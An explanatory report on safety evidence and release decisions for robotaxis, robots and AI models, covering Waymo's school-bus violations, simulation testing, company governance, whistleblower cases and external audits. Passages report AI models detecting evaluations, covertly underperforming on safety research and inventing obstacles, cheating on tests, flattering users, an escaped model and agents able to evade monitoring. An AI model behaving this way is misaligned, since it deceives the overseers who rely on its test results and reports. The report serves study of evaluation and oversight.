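These are Waymo's own calculations, but other researchers can repeat them because the company publishes its mileage and uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government. The comparison also depends on some estimates. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

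The result also covers a limited range of roads and weather. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too little on them, and none of the cities in its data gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark adjusts for the parts of a city where the cars drive but not for the time of day. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars could beat it without being safer than a sober, careful driver.

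Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the company says this is too few for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. That distance would be enough only if nobody died, and Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The strong result on serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely but does not measure the death rate.

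Tesla has published much less about its robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. In crash reports to the federal regulator that year, it withheld the descriptions of what had happened as confidential business information, so outsiders could count the crashes but often couldn't tell what the car had done. Tesla does publish crash rates for the driving software it sells to car owners, but those owners have to supervise it and may prevent many crashes. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

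### The school buses

Cars with good crash figures can still have a serious weakness. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

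Waymo found a software fault that had contributed and tried to fix it, but the incidents continued:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo assures the Austin district that software updates are in place |
| 17 November | All the affected cars have the updated software |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
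| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo illegally passes a school bus in Austin |

A recall of this kind is a software update, so the cars do not have to return to a workshop. Five of the 19 violations came after the letter of 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools. By 20 January the district had counted 24 violations, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), or 23, according to Education Week (2026).

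A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics. Favarò and colleagues warned in 2023 that overall rates can hide poor performance in a particular situation, which is why Waymo has a separate criterion for traffic rules. That criterion evidently missed this fault. It uses groups of scenarios that the company specifies in advance, so it depends on someone including the right variations of a stopped bus.

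The episode also shows how hard it is to confirm that a repair worked. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 200. To show that an update had brought the rate below that, testers would need about 600 correct stops in a row, across different streets, traffic and light. Waymo tested its software with the Austin district's buses in December, but a session with a few buses can cover only some of those conditions.

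Human error was also a cause. In March 2026 federal investigators reported that a mistake by a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, had let a Waymo pass a stopped bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Testing the driving software alone would not reveal such a mistake, so the company also has to test what the assistant can see, what questions the car sends and what happens when the answer is wrong.

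We can't tell from the Austin count whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses without knowing how often they stopped correctly, and the same figures for human drivers. A repeated violation that endangers children is a reason to act either way. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were travelling to and from school.

### Can a robot fail in simulation instead?

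Simulation avoids some of the difficulties of testing robots physically. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that real attempts take time, equipment and often a person to supervise the robot and reset the scene. A failed attempt may also break something or injure someone, for example if the robot presses its gripper into a person's hand.

A traditional simulator calculates the physics of a scene from digital models of each object. Engineers have to build those models, and soft objects, liquids and people are difficult to simulate accurately. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead used Veo, a video-generation model, which they trained further on recordings of robots. Given the first images from a robot's four cameras and the robot's planned movements, the model generates what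 the cameras would see next. The learned policy responds to those images as it would to real ones and plans more movements, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. A two-armed robot did five tasks at a table, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. The main comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some with misspelled instructions or instructions in another language. People watched each eight-second attempt and marked it a success or failure.

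The simulator ranked the versions in nearly the right order, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. It is therefore useful for deciding which of two versions to develop further, but less useful for deciding whether either is safe enough, because that depends on the actual failure rate.

The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They edited the images for the simulator and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

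A second measure is based on pairs of conditions that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Each condition is scored by the largest real difference in success rate among the misranked pairs that include it, or zero if there are none, and the scores are averaged over all conditions. The result was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a perfect ranking, so the simulator's ranking errors were few or small. Both figures are encouraging, but they describe one policy under a few conditions.

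The simulator also helped find hazards. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. In another scene it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers repeated both scenes with real equipment and props, and the robot did the same things. This method tests the robot's actions, unlike the ASIMOV questions described earlier, which test whether a model recognises a danger.

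A hazard that appears both in simulation and on the real robot is solid evidence, much stronger than a simulation that shows no hazards. The video model was unreliable at simulating contact, especially with small objects, which matters when a gripper touches a person's hand. It also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. The low predicted success rates can also hide hazards, because a simulated robot that fails to pick up a knife cannot go on to hurt anyone with it. Eight seconds of simulation is too short to show some consequences, such as a glass falling a minute after it is left at the edge of a table.

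Real trials also have limits. Even 1,600 of them with no unsafe actions would rule out only rates above about one in 530. The researchers suggest combining many simulated trials with a few careful real ones. For safety testing, the real trials could focus on situations where the simulation found a danger or is likely to be wrong.

### When an AI model recognises the test

A chatbot can answer thousands of test questions in a day, so an AI developer can repeat a test far more cheaply than a carmaker can drive another million miles. But the formula also assumes that trials resemble real use, which is harder to ensure because some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

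*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes the model's good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of ten but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them, a twenty-fifth of the real rate. If they run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour, the formula seems to rule out a rate above 0.3%. But only the 40 trials in which the model suspected nothing are informative, and those rule out only a rate above about 7%. More trials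 of the same kind would help very little.

This is the worst case. The test result would still carry over to real use if the model behaved equally well whether or not it suspected a test, or if it were just as suspicious in real use. Testers can look for a difference by making tests more realistic, for example by replaying records of real work, as OpenAI does. But a realistic test of dangerous behavior may still look suspicious because of what it offers the model, such as a chance to disable the company's monitoring.

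Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were also cheating more in evaluations (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A model that finds the answer key gets a high score without having the skill, so cheating can make it look more capable than it is. A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

Underperformance also distorts the result. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as research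 to make AI more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The comparison is well designed because testers do not need to know how capable Astra is. If only the stated purpose changes, a difference in score suggests that the model is holding back, but the comparison would miss a model that held back equally in both cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause. It linked the drop in score to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. Refusals would also have been easier to deal with, because testers can count them and report an upper limit, as OpenAI did for its biology tests.

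If the same thing happened in a test of dangerous abilities, a model could appear to stay below a capability threshold that it had crossed. A drop from 16% to 10% is a loss of three eighths, which would reduce a score of 60% on the laboratory-protocol test described earlier to 37.5%, well below the pass mark of 54%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI found the gap in safety research and did not show that it extends to dangerous abilities. The finding matters more directly to companies that use models to help with safety research, since the tests themselves could be worse than they look.

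A model can look less dangerous than it is if it suspects it is being tested or secretly underperforms. A developer that ignored these possibilities would tend to release models too early.

A test can also become too easy. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. New tests can be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder hacking test using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

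The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. According to the report, models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. The later results from OpenAI and the AI Security Institute are consistent with the report, which came out in February 2026.

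### What monitoring after release can make up for

Real use provides far more trials than any test programme, all under actual operating conditions. For example, a driverless fleet might cover four million miles a week and have a fault that causes one serious crash every ten million miles. Any affordable test drive would probably miss it. In service, the first crash would come after two and a half weeks on average, and the chance of getting through four weeks without one is about 20%. After a crash, the company could investigate, change the software in every car or suspend the service.

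Monitoring also shows whether Waymo's predictions were accurate. Accurate forecasts for earlier versions are a reason to trust the forecast for the next one. However, Favarò and colleagues expect it to take years to reach high confidence in measures such as injury rates.

However, monitoring finds the fault in this example only when somebody has a serious crash. It works best for failures that are frequent, visible and mild enough to tolerate while learning from them. As in the pharmacy's 1% trial, a gradual release limits early harm but also slows learning.

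Some failures are also hard to detect. Cameras on the buses revealed the violations in Austin, and without them the district might have had only a few complaints. A chatbot's mistakes can be even harder to notice, and someone who gets its help with a weapon has good reason not to report it.

The more control a company still has over its product, the more it can do in response to a warning. Waymo can take its cars off the road, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can block a user or withdraw the model. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

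## Who inside a company can stop a release?

Test results seldom settle whether a product is safe enough to release, so someone has to decide. At the large AI developers, and probably at most robot makers, the chief executive or another senior manager makes the final decision. Safety staff mostly advise. Company rules let some of them delay a release, but they still work for the managers whose decisions they might have to block.

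### The safety engineer at a robot company

A robot maker's product safety engineer typically leads the risk assessment, keeps the evidence behind it and signs a form before the product ships. The engineer can stop a release by refusing to sign only if the company's own procedure requires that signature. EU machinery law requires somebody to sign the declaration of conformity on the manufacturer's behalf but lets the company choose who, so a manager can sign if the engineer refuses. OSHA advises that everyone on an assessment team should sign, but this advice does not give any of them a veto.

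An engineer's refusal to approve a release still has some force because it leaves a record, and after an accident a court could ask why the company ignored it. But the record matters only if somebody gets hurt and it comes to light, while delaying a launch costs money immediately. A factory that buys the robot also has to assess the installation, so it may catch problems the maker let through, but a family buying a household robot has no such second check.

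### OpenAI's advisers and board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend whether to release a model, and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group decides whether the framework covers a borderline model, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a severe harm could come about. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

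The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. OpenAI says its leadership may also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the group wanted two more weeks to test attacks on a model's safeguards, leadership could still launch the next morning, and the group would have to take its objection to the board.

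The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. This would give the group a veto and make it harder to launch against expert advice. The case against a veto is that somebody has to weigh a release's benefits as well as its risks, and that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. A veto might also achieve less than it seems to, because leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can replace anyone it finds inconvenient after their one-year term.

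The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more formal power. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 framework also lets the board reverse leadership's decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and not an OpenAI employee. For the European Union, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives oversight to the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary.

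Directors depend on managers for information. The committee can ask for reports, but it has to know there is something to ask about. Timing also matters, because a company that reverses a release after launch cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI has given safety reviewers more power over training than the 2025 framework gives them over release. Under its September 2026 guidelines, any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run, though these leaders are still managers.

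### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but also has a large stake in the company and may have to hold back research he helped lead.

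If the two decide to go ahead, they first share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. They don't need approval from either, although the board can intervene as it can in any executive decision.

Such an officer also has fewer grounds to stop a release when the company's policy is weaker. Anthropic weakened its commitments to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has asked the company to restore them.

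Google DeepMind's councils have the strongest role on paper. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the critical capability levels can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The bodies named in the framework include the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer. These senior people could stop a launch, but they are also part of the management that wants it.

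| Who | Formal power over a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at a robot maker | Refuses to sign, if company procedure requires a signature | Senior managers |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay a release | The full board |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides jointly with the chief executive | The board |
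| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve the safety case | The framework names nobody |

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, looked at how other industries divide this work. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he applies to AI companies a model that is common in banking:

| Line | Who | What they would do at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Run evaluations, build safeguards and answer for the model's risks |
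| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Set the rules and challenge the product team's conclusions |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether everybody else follows the rules, and report to the board |

The model is meant to keep risks from being missed because each team assumes another is handling them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mostly does second-line work, but OpenAI describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so some members may review work from their own departments.

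Schuett argues for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He argues that auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture than managers do, and be a point of contact for worried employees.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests what an auditor might catch. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An auditor would have found the gap without a better estimate, by comparing the list of models in testing with the list of models under monitoring. However, the auditor could have called it a violation only if a company rule required the monitoring.

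California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has yet to test these claims. An internal auditor could have checked whether OpenAI was following its policies long before the attorney general sued.

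The main objection is that auditors are also employees. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture an audit team, that audits add friction, and that their quality depends on the people who do them. The usual remedy for capture is to have a committee of the board, not the chief executive, hire and dismiss the head of audit. This helps if the directors want to hear bad news, but much less if they are in as much of a hurry as management.

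Finding auditors with the right skills may be the harder problem. Few people can judge whether a test of a model's abilities in biology was any good, and many of those who can already work on the company's own evaluations. An auditor who comes from that team and hopes to return to it is not very independent, while one from outside it may be able to confirm only that somebody ran the test and filed the report.

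### How the GPT-4o update got through

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. A week later OpenAI published its own, unusually frank account of what had happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

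OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful. One rewarded the model during training when users had clicked "thumbs up" on an answer. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The review before launch produced these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
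| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI did not have one |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between launching on good metrics and holding back because of unease that nobody could measure. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

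The user trial shared a weakness with the training, so it was not independent confirmation. The training had rewarded answers that people liked, and the trial measured whether people liked the answers. A model that flatters its users would do well in both. This was another common-cause failure. Of those on the list, only the experts raised a doubt, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

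The formal safety bodies may never have had a reason to step in, because an update that made a chatbot too agreeable was probably not a case for the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI had moved persuasion risks out of the framework and into other policies in the version then in force, which was ten days old. OpenAI's account does not name the person or group that approved the launch.

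OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the update was clearly faulty, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The company then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is impressions and the user trial looks good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and run an early trial with users who volunteer. The promise to block on impressions addresses the decision that went wrong. But it sets no threshold for how strong an impression has to be, so a manager keen to launch could still decide that "slightly off" is not enough.

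### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was the head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, saying it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

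The whistleblower who sued Figure AI is best known for claiming that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports his claim that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer. He lost his job in September 2025, the same month investors valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. The complaint also raises the possibility that Figure misled investors.

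Figure AI denies the claims and says it fired Gruendel for poor performance. It intends to contest the suit. No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported.

The two sides disagree about Gruendel's warning and about why the company dismissed him, and the two questions need different evidence. Engineers could test the warning by measuring how hard the robot strikes, much as Kirschner and colleagues measured the contact forces of robot arms. A high reading would support the warning. Explaining the dismissal would require internal records, which might show whether his managers had criticised his work before he complained about theirs. If his account is right, he could take a concern straight to the chief executive but had no power to stop a release.

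A similar allegation involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer, who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued over the firing in June 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. A week later, the three published a letter disputing the company's reasons. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. These groups are supposed to hear safety concerns, but the researchers wrote to them publicly and after losing their jobs.

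OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. None of them appears to have sued, so a court may never decide who is right.

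Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control what information it shares, since details of how a model attacked another company could help criminals. But an evaluator can only judge what it is told. If staff are unsure what they may share, the safest course for each of them is to share less, even if the company's leadership never orders it. The researchers say their dismissal has already made former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear would matter even if OpenAI had a sound reason in these three cases.

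### What the public cases leave out

Internal review mostly makes news when it fails. Suppose reviewers at one company object to 40 releases over several years. Managers fix the problem in 36 cases and overrule the reviewers in four, one of which ends in a lawsuit. The public sees only that dispute, even though the reviewers got their way nine times out of ten. A company whose reviewers never dare to object has no disputes, so it looks better to the public.

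Lawsuits are therefore weak evidence of how often review works, or of which companies do it well. A company's silence is weak evidence too. *Who is Zico Kolter?* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

A few interventions are public. Waymo has blocked releases, and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused staff access to a new model. These examples show that companies do sometimes stop, but the companies chose to publish them, and a company is more likely to describe a pause that ended well than a dispute its safety team lost.

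The GPT-4o update is the most useful of these cases because nobody disputes the main facts. Testers had doubts, the company launched the update anyway, and the company says it was wrong to do so. The case shows one way review can fail without anyone hiding a result or punishing a critic.

### Protection for staff who report risks

An employee who can't stop a release may still be able to report it. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and, with some limits, ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A right like this is worth little if people lose their jobs for using it.

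Contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the demand and released former staff from it.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, limits such pressure. A developer of frontier models may not use a contract or company rule to prevent staff from making certain disclosures, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

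Large developers also need an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They have to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. A director who is the subject of a complaint does not see it. The channel gives the board information that does not pass through the managers in charge of the launch.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This demanding standard suits cases in which an employer blames poor performance.

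The protection has gaps:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who stumbles on a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws, and so would a contractor.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. An outside evaluator like METR is not on the list, and nor is a journalist. If OpenAI did fire Korbak over his contacts with METR, SB 53 might not help him.
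- The danger has to be very large. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably not have qualified.

SB 53 would not have helped Gruendel either. He lost his job before it took effect, and it covers developers of frontier models, not robot makers as such. Robot engineers have to rely on more general laws. California protects employees who report to a government agency or a superior what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But even an engineer who is right that a humanoid is dangerous may struggle to name a law it breaks, because the safety standard for robots that balance is unfinished and such standards are voluntary anyway.

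Federal workplace safety law also protects workers who report hazards to their employer or to OSHA, which could include reports that a robot endangers the staff who test it. A worker has only 30 days after retaliation, such as a dismissal, to complain to OSHA.

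## What can outside assessors and auditors establish?

People use the word *audit* for at least four kinds of outside work, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of work | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a product | What does this robot or model do under these conditions? | A laboratory measures how far a robot arm travels before it stops |
| Certifying a product | Does it meet the requirements of a published standard? | A laboratory checks a service robot against UL 3300 |
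| Checking a claim | Is something the company has said true? | An evaluator examines a developer's statement about how fast its research is going |
| Reviewing safety practice | Does the company as a whole manage its risks well? | An auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and looks at who can stop a release |

A good result in one of these areas is weak evidence about the others. A model might pass every test at a company that fails to monitor the models its own staff use. Strictly speaking, an audit also needs a stated standard to compare the company with. Most outside work on AI models has no such standard, so *external assessment* is a more accurate name for it.

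### What a test house does for a robot

A test house checks other companies' products for a fee. UL Solutions in the United States and the German TÜV companies, such as TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, are among the best known. A robot maker typically sends a sample robot along with its circuit diagrams, risk assessment and manual. The test house's engineers compare the documents with the standard and check important calculations, such as the failure rate behind a performance level. Then they test the robot, for example by measuring its stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load, or by disconnecting one of the two channels of an emergency stop to see whether the other still works.

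If the robot passes, the certificate names the model, the standard and any conditions of use. Assessors usually keep checking at the factory, because a maker could pass the test and later switch to a cheaper relay. In the United States, OSHA recognises private laboratories that certify certain workplace equipment and requires them to do follow-up inspections.

A certificate from an outside body means that people who had no part in the design reviewed the evidence and could have refused to approve it. The maker's own declaration of conformity may rest on the same tests, but the maker's engineers chose those tests and judged the results, and a customer may never see the evidence. The law requires outside assessment only for some machines.

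A test house can't make up for missing standards or data. In the Siemens humanoid cell, it could have assessed the light curtain and the safety controller, but it also would have lacked a failure rate for the balancing software. A certificate for a robot arm doesn't cover the gripper and conveyor that an integrator adds later.

Certifiers can also be deceived. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, which had approved its quality system. The inspectors mainly checked procedures and records, not the implants. AI developers can have their procedures certified too. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers how an organisation manages its AI work but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

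### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, verify its safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also examine models that only the company's staff use.

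Since some audits can establish much more than others, the paper grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and method | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited confidential information, much of it taken on trust | A particular system has the properties described, if what the company told the auditor is true |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | The company's main safety claims agree with its internal evidence |
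| AAL-3 | Deeper access across the whole company, with few assumptions left unchecked | The claims hold up with little need to trust the company, but it could still have deceived the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect deliberate concealment | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

One claim that matters after the break-in at Hugging Face is that a developer monitors every AI agent it runs internally. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring system and accept the company's list of monitored agents. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read the monitoring records and interview the people who respond to alarms. An AAL-3 auditor might compare the list with records of what the company's computers had run, which could reveal an unlisted agent. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out falsified records and hidden computers.

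Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so nobody can currently guarantee catching a developer that is determined to cheat, and anyone reading an audit still has to assume that the company acted in good faith.

The paper also proposes that audit findings expire. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. A robot certificate is similar, since it applies to the design that the laboratory tested. But a developer may change its models every few weeks, so the auditor would have to monitor the company continuously as well as visit it.

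The proposal has support from people with relevant experience, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. Some of these organisations would get more work if developers adopted it. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every claim.

### What assessors have seen and found

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives testers models intended for release, and allows deeper access when a test needs it. Some outside assessors have reviewed a method instead of running tests. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to look for flaws in it,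 and changed the procedure after their comments. Such a review can find flaws in a method, but it depends on the company to report the results correctly.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model come too late to prevent harm during internal use, and that they leave out the company's monitoring and rules. Apollo, which looks for deception by AI models, has also encountered models that recognise tests. It found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more often, at one point writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the lower rate of misbehaviour.

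In early 2026, METR assessed companies instead of individual releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR could not have supported that conclusion by testing public chatbots alone. The companies approved which confidential details METR could publish.

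During three weeks inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also attacked the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A test house, by contrast, would normally check a repair before issuing a certificate.

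METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and reached varying verdicts. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that the company's redactions were justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey about the use of AI, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its questions and their framing. METR was evidently willing to publicly contradict a company that had given it access.

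### METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026

METR's largest assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

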